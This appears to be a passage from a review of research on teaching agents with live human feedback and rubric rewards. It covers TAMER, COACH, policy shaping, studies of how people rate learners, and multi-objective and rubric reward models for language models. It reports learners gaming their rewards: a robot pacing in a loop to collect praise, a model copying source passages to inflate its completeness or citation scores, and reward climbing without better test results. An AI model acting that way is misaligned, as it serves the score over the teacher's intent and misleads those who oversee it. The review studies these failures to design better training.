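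Ho and colleagues followed tapering over a longer period by having 41 people train a single dog over 13 "game days". The dog was scripted to improve and then to perform perfectly from the fifth day to the eleventh. Rewards for the correct steps on the way to the house fell by roughly 0.05 a day on a scale from −1 to 1, but were still clearly positive on the twelfth day. If people reported pure advantages, praise for a step that the dog always takes should have dropped to zero. Teachers seem to mix "that was better than usual" with "that was right", so a learner that assumes praise means only one of these will be partly wrong.

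In a similar experiment with 37 people, teachers' ratings of the dog's ability closely matched its true ability, with an average correlation of 0.95. Their ratings of its day-to-day improvement had a correlation of only 0.44 with its actual improvement. Praise for improvement may therefore be less reliable than praise for getting something right.

In the kitchen experiment, by contrast, participants sent more messages per action as training went on, at least over the first three quarters of a session. Thomaz and colleagues had expected feedback to decline, as it had with an online chat agent called Cobot. Interviews suggested that people gave more feedback once they realised it was working. These findings are compatible if teachers give more feedback while a learner is visibly improving and less once it has mastered the task. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin,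 Peng and colleagues, 2015) also cites earlier work in which a learner's mistakes brought the rate of feedback back up.

### What silence means

Most of these experiments required teachers to respond to every action, but Loftin and colleagues let them stay silent. Teachers had to train a virtual dog in the middle of the screen to run towards rats, which approached from 12 points around the edges, one every two seconds. Teachers could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing.

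The researchers sorted training sessions by whether the teacher reacted to more than half of the correct actions and whether the teacher reacted to more than half of the incorrect ones. In two studies with 105 volunteers, 125 of 227 sessions were reward-focused, meaning that the teacher usually rewarded correct actions and ignored incorrect ones. In 93 sessions, the teacher usually reacted to both. Only six sessions were punishment-focused, meaning that the teacher usually punished incorrect actions and ignored correct ones. In the other three, the teacher usually ignored both.

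When a teacher is reward-focused, silence suggests that the dog's action was wrong. Loftin and colleagues model this with three probabilities: that the teacher misjudges an action, that the teacher stays silent after an action they think is right, and that the teacher stays silent after one they think is wrong. The table applies the model to three kinds of teacher. It is based on teachers misjudging 8.5% of actions, the estimate for the volunteers, and on right and wrong actions being equally likely before the silence is taken into account. "Usually" means 90% of the time and "seldom" means 10%.

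| Teacher's habit | Silence after a right action | Silence after a wrong action | Chance that an action met with silence was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually rewards, seldom punishes | 17% | 83% | 17% |
| Usually does both | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Usually punishes, seldom rewards | 83% | 17% | 83% |

Teachers who focus on punishment tend to stay silent when an action is correct. A learner that counts this silence as a reward of zero will gradually lose confidence in the correct action. A learner that ignores silence avoids this mistake, but it loses useful information from every teacher except those who respond to every action.

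The volunteers also trained a learner that inferred each teacher's habits from the feedback they gave. It reached a fully correct policy in significantly fewer steps than a similar learner that ignored silence. But only 26 people completed training in that comparison, and about three quarters of the sessions began with a reward-focused strategy, so silence was unusually informative.

Teaching style differed greatly between groups of participants. Loftin and colleagues had recruited some of the volunteers from dog-training groups, where rewarding good behaviour and ignoring bad is common advice. Of the volunteers' sessions, 55% were reward-focused, compared with 11% (59 of 519) among Mechanical Turk workers doing the same task. In 446 of the workers' sessions, the teacher usually reacted to both right and wrong actions. Replacing the dog with a robot made no significant difference to how people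 taught, so their background seems to have mattered more than the learner's appearance. A developer who learned what silence meant in one group of users could badly misinterpret it in another.

*Policy Shaping with Human Teachers* (2015) collected feedback from 26 people on a game like Pac-Man and found that the feedback's usefulness depended on the instructions researchers gave the teachers and on how the algorithm interpreted silence. The human feedback also trained a better player than feedback from a program that knew one winning strategy, probably because people didn't discourage other ways of winning.

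### Two buttons or eleven numbers

A rating from 0 to 10 can carry up to 3.5 bits, compared with one bit for "good" or "bad". But the extra detail is useless if people pick their numbers carelessly. In *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) had 90 Mechanical Turk workers watch a robot arm trying to press a green button. Half rated each three-second clip as good or bad, and half rated it from 0 to 10. The last 100 of the 200 clips repeated the first 100, but nobody told the workers.

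| Type of rating | Share of clips given the same rating twice | Share expected from random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10, exact match | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10, within one point | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10, within two points | 77.7% | 40% |

The last column gives the agreement of a person who chose every option equally often, which Yu and colleagues don't report. It shows that the two-point margin is generous but doesn't account for all of the agreement. If small differences are ignored, people were about as consistent with numbers as with buttons. They were fairly inconsistent with both, even though the task was easy enough for a child to judge. Rating 200 nearly identical clips takes about half an hour, so boredom may account for some of the inconsistency.

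More than half of the participants were more generous the second time, although the robot had done the same things. Participants differed from each other even more. The average participant's pattern of feedback differed significantly from that of 58% of the others in the group when they used two buttons, and 84% when they used numbers. One person may give a 6 where another gives an 8 to express the same approval, so a learner that treats ratings as reward will give more weight to people who use the high end of the scale.

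Yu and colleagues designed a filter called STEADY to deal with this. It splits each teacher's first 20 scores at their average into a favourable group and an unfavourable one, then puts each new score in whichever group keeps the two further apart. It gives more weight to scores that clearly belong to one group and less to those near the other. For a teacher who only uses numbers from 6 to 9, a 6 counts as criticism, even though it is above the middle of the scale.

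The researchers trained one learner on each person's feedback and ran each learner on the real robot ten times. Scores could range from −50 to 14. Learners trained on filtered numbers scored on average 4.2 points higher than those trained on "good" or "bad", and 5.1 points higher than those trained on raw numbers, from which five was subtracted so that low ratings became negative. Raw numbers were therefore no better than "good" or "bad", and the benefit came from interpreting the numbers relative to the person who gave them. The test used the same button-pressing task, where good and bad behaviour are fairly easy to separate, so it is less clear how well the filter would work on tasks where they aren't.

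### Sensible teachers, unequal results

Teachers can disagree about scores even when they agree about the goal. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 36 people sit with a real robot while it played the card game Set. The player has to find three cards that are either all the same or all different in each of four features: number, shape, colour and fill. Each board had only one correct answer. After every attempt, participants scored the robot from 1 to 10.

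The robot's scripted mistakes came close to the answer in different ways. It might choose two of the three correct cards but get most of the features wrong because of the third, or choose three wrong cards that matched the rules on three features out of four. Everyone gave partial credit, but for different things. Nine people's scores depended significantly only on the number of correct cards, seven people's only on the number of correct features, and 20 people's on both.

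Georgiou and colleagues then fitted a simple scoring formula to each person and used it to label millions of simulated boards. They trained a separate neural network on each set of labels and tested it on 1,000 new boards. The networks found the right cards 62.9% of the time on average, ranging from 3.2% to 100%. Teachers who knew more about machine learning or had played Set before didn't produce significantly better learners.

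Any formula that gives credit for correct cards or features, and never subtracts any, ranks the right answer first, so a perfect learner could have succeeded with any of them. The results differed because this particular network learned more easily from some formulas' scores than from others'. The size of the differences may be specific to this game and this network. Because the formulas were perfectly consistent, which no real teacher is, the simulation isolates the effect of the scoring rule but doesn't predict how the 36 people would have done as teachers.

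### Keeping teachers at it

These tasks are tiny, and the researchers set the goal of each one, so they can count errors. But real teachers probably differ more than these experiments show. Two people who ask for a letter to a widow may disagree about what makes a good letter, as well as how to score one.

The findings may also apply to some kinds of feedback on language models more than others. A rater who sees two answers side by side can judge them against each other, so the model's past performance should matter less than the dog's did. A user who works with one assistant every day gets used to a certain standard and might well give a thumbs-up to a mediocre draft after a run of bad ones, though none of these experiments tested that.

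Most participants were also being paid, and many had to respond before they could continue, whereas ordinary users can stop. In *Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents*, Li, Hung and colleagues (2014) studied what keeps people teaching. Their 85 participants used a Facebook app to train an agent to clear lines in a game. One group had a plain training interface, and a second also saw how the agent's performance had changed. A third group had both of these and a leaderboard comparing their agent with those of their friends and other users. A fourth had all of this and received Facebook notifications about their ranking.

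People with a leaderboard trained for longer and gave more feedback, and their agents played better. Notifications raised the average training time further but lowered the median, so a few enthusiasts probably account for the increase. The notifications didn't improve the agents' play. People who looked at the leaderboard more often also trained for longer, though this could be because they spent more time in the app.

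The amount of approval a learner receives therefore depends partly on what the interface shows the teacher. This is useful when feedback is scarce, but a leaderboard also gives people a reason to teach that is unrelated to the task. This does little harm in a game with an objective score, because the best way to climb the leaderboard is to teach well. But if users' approval were the only measure of an assistant, people competing for a high score could do best by approving of everything.

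## Experiments on agents trained live by one person

The dog owner's biscuits could make pacing back and forth more rewarding than going indoors. MacGlashan and colleagues say that failures of this kind led researchers to treat live feedback as a comment on the agent's behaviour instead of as reward. Three families of algorithms resulted, each based on a different interpretation of the comment.

### When praise pays for pacing

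Suppose a robot stands on the first of four tiles in a row, with its charging dock on the fourth. The teacher gives +1 for each step towards the dock and nothing for a step away, and the session ends when the robot docks. Going straight to the dock earns a total of 3. A robot that walks to the third tile and then paces between the third and the second earns +1 on every other step for as long as it keeps pacing.

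Discounting later rewards doesn't necessarily help. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot on the third tile gets 1 for docking. If it keeps pacing back and forth instead, it gets 0 for each step back and a discounted reward for each return (0.9, then 0.73, and so on), which adds up to 4.74. If the teacher penalizes each backward step by 0.5, pacing is still worth 2.1. Docking becomes the better choice only when the penalty exceeds 0.71.

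Pacing in a loop is worth more to the robot than docking only because the praise stops once it docks, and most teachers would stop praising it then. If the robot kept earning +1 per step for sitting at the dock, docking would be worth 10 and pacing could never be worth more.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example. A designer who wants an agent to patrol a room might reward it at each corner and penalise it for crossing the middle. A standard reinforcement learner would stay in one corner and collect its reward indefinitely.

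Treating feedback as reward has sometimes worked. MacGlashan and colleagues cite a prosthetic arm and a chat agent that learned from many users. But if the agent maximises feedback, the teacher has to check that feedback for loops of actions the agent could repeat to keep collecting reward. Very few of the people who trained virtual dogs managed to do this.

### TAMER

Knox and Stone (2008) proposed TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), an agent that predicts its teacher's feedback and looks no further ahead.

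1. In the current state s, the agent predicts the feedback Ĥ(s, a) that the teacher would give for each possible action a, and takes the action with the highest prediction.
2. The teacher watches and may send a number, h.
3. The algorithm divides the credit for h among the agent's recent actions, according to how long people usually take to react.
4. It moves the prediction for each of those actions towards h, and moves it further for actions with more credit.

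Step 4 reduces the error w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)², where w is the probability that the teacher was responding to that action. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) assume that people react between 0.2 and 4 seconds after an action and that every delay in this range is equally likely. If the agent acts once a second, a button press gives 21% of the credit to the action of the last second and 26% to each of the three before it.

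In the corridor, a TAMER agent learns to predict a reward of 1 for stepping forward and 0 for stepping back, so it goes to the dock. Choosing by immediate reward alone is equivalent to using a discount factor of zero, so the agent gains nothing by repeating the loop. Approval-directed agents, a proposed design for more capable AI, also act without looking ahead.

TAMER relies on the teacher, rather than the agent, to look ahead. If the teacher praises the robot only when it docks, the agent predicts feedback of 0 for both directions on the first tile, so its predictions don't favour moving forward. TAMER therefore treats feedback as roughly the Q-value of each action under the behaviour the teacher has in mind.

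Knox and Stone tested TAMER on Tetris. By its third game, the agent cleared more than 50 lines on average, and it learned about ten times faster than the best agents that taught themselves. In a follow-up experiment, reported in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), trainers were told to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of real training.

Later researchers extended TAMER to account for future feedback. *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) uses the predicted feedback to learn a value function, and its agent picks the action with the highest expected total feedback. This could help when the teacher praises only the final result, but it also makes loops possible again. MacGlashan and colleagues note that an earlier version that accounted for future feedback needed a model of the environment and special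 treatment of the end of a task.

### Policy shaping

Shane Griffith and colleagues introduced policy shaping in 2013. It treats each piece of feedback as a vote, which may be mistaken, on whether an action was right. For every pair of state and action, the algorithm keeps a count Δ, the number of "right" votes minus the number of "wrong" ones. It also needs an estimate C of how often the teacher votes correctly. Zhang and colleagues give the probability that the action is right as

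C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If the teacher is correct 80% of the time, one "right" vote gives an action an 80% probability of being right, two votes give it 94%, and an action with no votes stays at 50%. The agent multiplies this probability by the one it would have given the action from its own experience, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose an agent in a maze has learned from the game's score to go left 60% of the time and right 40%. A fairly reliable teacher then votes twice for going right. Multiplying the agent's probabilities by those implied by the votes gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for left and 0.4 × 0.94 = 0.376 for right. The agent now goes right 56% of the time, which reflects both the votes and its own experience.

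The votes in this method don't add up over time as reward does, so an agent can't gain by repeating a loop of actions to collect them. Zhang and colleagues group the method with those that treat feedback as reward, but Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, classifies the votes as labels on the policy, which seems more accurate.

The drawback is that early votes count as much as recent ones. A teacher who praises a clumsy detour five times early in training has to criticise it five times later to return it to 50%. Counting votes also works only if the same situation recurs, which is a reasonable assumption on a small grid but rarely true with camera images.

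### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for teachers who judge an action against what the agent usually does. In ordinary actor-critic algorithms, one component, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates how much better or worse than expected each one turned out. COACH replaces the critic's estimates with the teacher's feedback.

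1. The agent chooses an action according to its policy.
2. The teacher sends a number, f, or stays silent.
3. The algorithm goes back by the teacher's typical reaction time and works out which change to the policy would make the action taken at that moment more likely.
4. It makes this change in proportion to f. A negative f makes the action less likely, and silence changes nothing.

The policy's parameters θ change by α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a), where α sets the step size and ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that raises the action's probability fastest.

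If f is the advantage, this is a standard way of improving a policy that converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. Suppose three actions have Q values of 1, 2 and 3, and the teacher gives each action's advantage as feedback. V is close to the Q value of whichever action the agent nearly always takes.

| The agent nearly always takes | V | Feedback for the worst action | Feedback for the middle action | Feedback for the best action |
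|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worst action | 1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| The middle action | 2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| The best action | 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The middle action receives +1 while the agent prefers the worst action and −1 once it prefers the best. COACH benefits from both signals because the first moves the agent away from the worst action and the second keeps it from returning to the middle one. In policy shaping, the two signals cancel out. TAMER fits a single prediction to both, which falls somewhere between them depending on how much weight recent feedback gets.

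COACH also handles fading praise well. The teacher can stop praising the best action once the agent has mastered it, because the policy doesn't change without feedback. So the teacher doesn't have to announce when training is over.

The guarantee requires teachers to report true advantages, but they can't see the agent's policy and have to estimate it by watching the agent. In the virtual-dog study, people's feedback only roughly matched the advantage. COACH can still learn from feedback that has the right sign but the wrong size, though the proof doesn't cover that case.

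*Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020) predicted another problem with the formula, which is that feedback has less effect as the policy becomes more certain. In a common type of policy, each action has a preference score, and a punishment of −1 lowers the chosen action's score by α × (1 − π), where α is the learning rate and π is the probability of choosing that action. If the agent takes the action half the time, the score falls by 0.5α. If it takes the action 99% of the time, the score falls by only 0.01α, so the teacher may struggle to correct an established habit.

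### Five behaviours on a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. It could drive forward or backward, turn either way or do nothing. The trainer used a Nintendo Wii controller to give feedback of +1, −1 or +4. The only objects that mattered were a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top.

The trainer taught the robot five behaviours.

- In push–pull, the robot drives towards the ball when it is far away and backs off when it is near.
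- In hide, it backs away from a near ball and turns away from a far one.
- In ball following, it drives to the ball.
- In alternate, it goes back and forth between the ball and the cylinder.
- In cylinder navigation, it drives to the cylinder.

Each behaviour took less than two minutes to teach, including the time spent checking that it worked. Push–pull is the most relevant to whether approval can teach behaviour that depends on the situation, because driving forward is right at one distance and wrong at another. The robot learned this from signals that did not specify distance.

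For the last behaviour, the trainer borrowed a technique from animal training. The trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and pressed +4. This signal applied to much earlier actions than the others did. COACH keeps a fading record of recent actions, and for +1 and −1 an action's share of the feedback fell to about a fifth after one second. For +4, it was still above 80% after a minute. One press could therefore reward the whole approach, and afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

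The researchers also trained the robot with TAMER, which learned the first three behaviours but failed at the other two. It tended to forget what it had learned, so the trainer had to repeat earlier feedback. To show why, they built a test in which the robot had to stay still whenever it saw the ball and drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. The trainer used many rapid presses to teach it to stay still, and these added up to a large reward. Later, when the robot correctly stayed still in front of both objects, the trainer rewarded it with a single press, and it drove forward.

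Suppose the rapid presses had trained the robot to predict feedback of 5 for staying, while it predicted 3 for driving forward. After a single +1 for staying, a TAMER agent lowers its prediction for staying towards 1, and once that prediction drops below 3, the robot drives forward. In COACH, any positive feedback makes staying more likely.

It is unclear how far this comparison generalises. The trainer was one of the paper's authors and gradually reduced the praise, which works well with COACH but badly with TAMER. TAMER also had no equivalent of COACH's far-reaching +4 feedback. The researchers describe the results as qualitative and don't report how often each method failed over repeated attempts. The finding that TAMER unlearns behaviour is more convincing, because unlearning follows directly from treating each feedback value as a target to predict.

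### Learning from raw images

The researchers had written the code that the robot used to pick out pink and orange. Later, deep versions of both TAMER and COACH used neural networks to learn from raw images.

Warnell and colleagues trained Deep TAMER agents to play the Atari game Bowling, each with 15 minutes of feedback from a person. The agents' input was the two most recent screen images. Several deep reinforcement learning methods had reached only 35 to 70 points out of 270 after days of training. The Deep TAMER agents often scored higher than the people who taught them, so you evidently don't have to be good at a game to teach it this way, as long as you can tell good play from bad.

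Training in fifteen minutes was possible partly because the network had already learned to compress and reconstruct screen images from random play, so the teacher's feedback had to train only the layers that predict approval. The algorithm also stored each piece of feedback and trained on it repeatedly. The agent needed a few thousand time steps with its teacher, compared with about 10 million simulated steps in the preference experiments of Christiano and colleagues.

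Arumugam and colleagues used the same kind of preparation for Deep COACH. Their agent lived in a square room in the video game Minecraft, with a gold block in the middle, and could move forward or turn left or right. In one task it had to walk to the block, and in the other it had to keep circling the room clockwise. Two of the authors trained the agent, giving fewer than 100 signals over 10 to 15 minutes. The game ran at a fifth of its normal speed to give them time to react.

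Deep COACH learned both tasks. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but on patrol it often stopped, and in some trials it forgot what it had learned and never recovered. Deep COACH sometimes cut through the middle of the room, but it almost always corrected itself after a few more updates. These results come from five trials of the first task and three of the second.

The original COACH, running on the same preprocessed images with a simpler policy, failed to learn the patrol and was unreliable at reaching the block. Sometimes it repeated one action whatever the trainers did. Arumugam and colleagues suspect that the simple policy caused these failures, but Najar and colleagues' argument also predicts them. Deep COACH counters the problem with a term in its update that keeps the policy's action probabilities fairly even, so that a few signals can change which action is most likely and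 the trainer sees the effect at once. Arumugam and colleagues care about this because they expect people to give up on an agent that doesn't seem to respond.

The Minecraft trainers mostly criticised at first, unlike the cake-baking participants, who mostly praised. The Minecraft trainers were experts who knew the algorithm, so their habits may be a poor guide to how other people would teach it. Arumugam and colleagues leave tests with ordinary users to later work.

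### One algorithm for several kinds of teacher

Developers seldom know in advance what a teacher's numerical feedback will represent. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) compared algorithms under three kinds of simulated feedback: the immediate reward for a step, a 1 or 0 for whether the step matched the teacher's intended policy, and the advantage.

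Shah and colleagues first found that the original COACH ignores the discount factor. If going left brings 4 points and then 10, while going right brings 10 points immediately, left is better when the discount factor is above 0.6 and right is better when it is below. COACH goes left either way when the feedback is reward, because it counts later points in full. Their corrected version, E-COACH, gives less weight to feedback later in an episode, and they proved that it converges under all three kinds of feedback.

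They then ran ten copies of each algorithm for 150 episodes on a grid of 100 squares. E-COACH did well with all three kinds of feedback, as did Q-learning, a standard algorithm that treats whatever it receives as reward. TAMER did well when the feedback showed whether a step was right, not very well when it was the advantage, and badly when it was immediate reward. Shah and colleagues mention other experiments, though, in which TAMER handled advantages well.

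This last result is consistent with the corridor example, where the same sort of algorithm paced back and forth. For feedback of 1 or 0, the proof that the teacher's policy earns the most assumes that correct behaviour keeps earning 1 at every future step. In the corridor, the feedback stops when the robot docks, so the assumption fails and the robot earns more by pacing. Whether ordinary reinforcement learning is safe with this kind of feedback therefore depends on how the task ends, which a teacher is unlikely to think about.

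The simulated teachers were also perfectly consistent. Bahrpeyma says COACH has been proven to converge locally if feedback means what COACH assumes it means, but finds no such guarantee for TAMER or policy shaping. None of these results guarantees that the agent will end up doing what a real, inconsistent person wanted.

### What later work has kept

TAMER's main idea, a model that stands in for the teacher, is still in use. Arumugam and colleagues say TAMER inspired the preference method of Christiano and colleagues, which became the basis of RLHF. When a reward model scores a chat assistant's whole answer once, the assistant can't get more reward by repeating a loop of actions. The problem could return for an agent that gets a score for each of many steps.

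Researchers still use live scores, but now process them differently. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) builds on GUIDE, a system that trains a reward model on a person's live feedback so that learning can continue after the person leaves. Pref-GUIDE turns the scores into comparisons between moments a short time apart. If a teacher gives one moment a 3 and another, a few seconds later, a 6, the learner records only that the second was better. If the teacher becomes stricter over the next ten minutes, nearby moments should still be ranked correctly, even though the same behavior now gets a lower score. This addresses the changing standards that motivated COACH, without assuming that each score is an advantage.

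*Pref-GUIDE* also reports that using live scores directly as frequent reward has worked very well on difficult visual tasks. Recent researchers therefore still sometimes treat a person's scores as reward, the interpretation that TAMER and COACH set out to replace. But they mostly no longer expect one person to keep watching until the agent has learned everything.

In robotics, scores are now usually one of several kinds of teaching. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey of how people teach robots to handle objects, reports promising results from combining scores with corrections, in which the teacher shows the robot what to do instead. Scores can also keep bad examples out of the training data. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) points out that researchers have paid less attention to whether users can tell if their feedback improved the agent.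 This is a serious gap for live teaching, because people can't correct the effects of their feedback if they can't see them.

### How far signals alone have reached

The experiments that report teaching times are short, and so are the lists of things the agents could do.

| Experiment | What the agent learned | Teaching time | Variety of situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| COACH on a TurtleBot | Five ways of moving around a ball and a cylinder | Under 2 minutes each | Two objects, near or far |
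| Deep TAMER | To play Bowling | 15 minutes | One game |
| Deep COACH | To walk to a block and to patrol a room | 10 to 15 minutes | One room |

These training times are impressive for agents that began with no knowledge of the task. Fewer than 100 signals of "good" or "bad", which carry under 100 bits plus whatever their timing adds, were enough to teach an agent a patrol. The agents learned to choose actions based on what was in front of them, and in Bowling they could outperform their teachers.

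But each task had a single aim that the trainer could judge at a glance. No agent had to balance two qualities, such as speed and gentleness, or work out that a rule applied only to some people. The researchers also trained and tested Deep COACH in the same room, so its results don't show whether the agent would patrol a different one.

The number of possible actions is a more basic obstacle. Najar and colleagues point out that a robot learning from evaluative feedback still has to try different actions before it finds the right one, and a teacher can praise only what the robot has tried. A robot with three actions to choose from soon finds the right one, but a learner writing a letter has far too many options to find the right ones by trial, unless it already knows how to write. In their experiments, the teacher could also use gestures to tell the robot what to do next, though the robot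 had to work out what each gesture meant. The robot learned faster and needed fewer signals from its teacher.

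## Experiments that score approval on several dimensions

The people who trained robots with buttons taught one thing at a time, so a single signal was usually enough. But a language model's answer can be accurate, blunt and too long at once, so developers have tried collecting several judgements of the same answer to show the model what was wrong with it as well as how bad it was.

### Marking the sentence at fault

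In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model to answer factual questions in a few sentences, using background passages supplied with each question. The same group of workers compared pairs of answers, as in ordinary RLHF, and separately marked the faulty parts of single answers. Each task took about six minutes per question.

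The marked answers trained the learner as follows.

1. Workers marked any text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and any claims that the passages didn't support. They also noted what the answer as a whole had left out.
2. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each type of fault. The relevance model checks every clause, the factual model checks every sentence, and the completeness model scores the whole answer.
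3. During reinforcement learning, the relevance and factual models give +1 for a clean piece of text and −1 for a faulty one. The learner receives each score at the end of the piece it refers to, and the completeness score at the end of the answer.
4. The algorithm multiplies the relevance scores by 0.3, the factual scores by 0.5 and the completeness score by 0.3, then adds together any scores that fall at the same point.

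A one-clause sentence that is relevant but gives a wrong date scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. If the next sentence is relevant and correct, it scores 0.8. This scoring still rewards the correct sentence, whereas a thumbs-down on the whole answer would not.

Workers then compared the two learners' answers to 200 test questions. Overall, they preferred the fine-grained learner's answer on 61 questions and the ordinary RLHF learner's on 49, and called the rest ties. Chance could easily produce a gap that small. The result for completeness was clearer, at 39 to 19. After ordinary RLHF, the learner made far fewer factual errors but wrote more irrelevant or repetitive text than before training.

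This may be because overall quality is hard to judge when answers have several different faults. The reward model that Wu and colleagues trained on overall preferences picked the answer people preferred in only 57.2% of pairs, when guessing would get 50%. The completeness model picked the more complete answer in 70.9% of pairs.

The fine-grained feedback showed both what was wrong and where. A second experiment tested the effect of location alone. The researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write less toxic text, using only an automatic toxicity detector to score it. One model received a single score for the whole text, while another received a reward for each sentence based on how much that sentence had raised or lowered the toxicity. Apart from a constant, the sentence rewards add up to the single score, so only the placement of the reward differed. When each model wrote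 four continuations of a prompt, the most toxic of the four scored 0.081 on average with sentence-level rewards and 0.130 with a single score.

Separate reward models also let a developer change how much each quality counts. When Wu and colleagues raised the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4, answers became about a third shorter, but the share of sentences that passed the factual check fell from 86% to 76%. When they removed the relevance model, the learner copied long stretches of the passages and got a very high completeness score.

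### Ratings whose weights depend on the prompt

Asking people to rate the whole answer on named qualities is often simpler. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, had about 200 people rate answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity (the amount of detail). The researchers kept 37,120 rated answers.

Fixed weights would suit some prompts badly, because safety should count for a lot when someone asks about poisons and very little when someone asks for help with algebra. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a reward model called ArmoRM that adjusts the weights for each prompt. It predicts 19 ratings for each answer, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second, smaller network takes only the prompt as input and gives each rating a weight,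 with the weights adding up to 1. The final score is the weighted sum of the ratings. The researchers trained the second network on pairs of answers, so that the better answer in each pair would score higher.

Suppose ArmoRM used three ratings, from 0 to 10, for accuracy, gentleness and brevity, and applied one set of weights to a letter to a solicitor and another to a letter to a widow. The table lists the weights in that order.

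| Draft | Accuracy | Gentleness | Brevity | Solicitor (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | Widow (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 9 | 3 | 6 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Gentle | 7 | 8 | 5 | 6.8 | 7.4 |

The blunt draft is better for the solicitor and worse for the widow, even though its ratings are the same. A teacher would want a learner to pick up this kind of dependence on the situation. But if the woman forgets to mention the funeral in her request, nothing in it would lead the second network to choose the widow's weights.

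Most of the 19 ratings also tended to rise with verbosity, so a weighted sum would have favoured long answers. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the others, choosing the multiple that removed the correlation.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The single-score model it was built from scored 83.6. Most of the gain came from reasoning and difficult chat questions, and ArmoRM did slightly worse on ordinary chat. ArmoRM had also received extra training on the ratings, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from keeping the scores separate.

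Other evidence suggests that rating extra qualities does not help. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, compared with 92.4 for one trained on all five qualities. Training on helpfulness ratings and then on comparisons raised the score to 93.7, so combining two kinds of judgement about overall quality did help.

### Rubrics

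Since then, much of the work has moved to rubrics, in which a judge checks an answer against a written list of criteria that can differ for every prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write lists of 7 to 20 items for questions in medicine and science, usually with a reference answer to work from. A second language model judged the learner's answers.

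One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient should receive over four hours. The list includes two "essential" items, the right formula and a recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents, and an "important" one, an explanation of why doctors first give only part of the calculated amount. Essential items have a weight of 1.0 and important ones 0.7, and the score is the weight of the items the answer satisfies divided by the total weight of all the items. If these were the only three items, an answer that left out only the explanation would score 2.0 / 2.7, or 0.74.

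Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole list and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. This worked best overall, and the rubric results in the table come from it. The test set is 1,000 medical conversations from a benchmark called HealthBench.

| Reward during training | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| One rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| One rating, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
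| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Adding a rubric gained 8.1 points without a reference answer and 4.2 points with one. HealthBench marks answers against rubrics that doctors wrote, so the test probably favours learners trained on rubrics. On a multiple-choice science test, where that advantage doesn't apply, the best rubric method scored about 7% higher, in relative terms, than the plain rating.

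In every row, the learner received one number per answer. The rubric therefore helped mainly by improving the judge's number. When Gunjal and colleagues tested judges separately, they also found that a judge with a rubric agreed more often with the preferred answer, and that weaker judges benefited most.

The choice of rubric items matters more than their weights. In another comparison, learners trained on full rubrics scored 37.2%, compared with 34.9% for those trained only on the essential items. Removing the importance labels from the full rubrics raised the score to 38.8%. A fixed list for all prompts, with items such as "response is concise", did worse than lists written for each prompt.

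A rubric written before training can't cover every bad habit a model will develop. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to search for sources and write long reports, and updated the rubrics as it learned.

1. Before training, a language model writes a starting list for each question, based on documents from a web search. This list stays in use throughout.
2. At each training step, the learner writes several answers to the question. The rubric-writing model compares them and adds criteria for strengths that the list doesn't cover and for faults that have appeared.
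3. A judge scores each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion.
4. The system deletes added criteria on which all the answers score the same, and keeps those on which they differ most.

For example, a learner can raise its citation score by copying its sources word for word. The rubric-writing model can then add a criterion that penalises copying.

Across four tests of long answers, the average score rose from 53.9 before reinforcement learning to 65.6 after it. Updating the lists contributed little of this gain, since training with only the starting lists lowered scores by at most two points. In a shorter experiment, a general instruction to judge quality barely changed the average and lowered the score on three of the four tests, while lists based on a web search raised the average by two points. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher reward during training did not always mean a better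 score on the tests.

The fourth step has a weakness, because a criterion on which answers differ a lot isn't necessarily important. An added safety rule that the learner seldom breaks could drop off the list.

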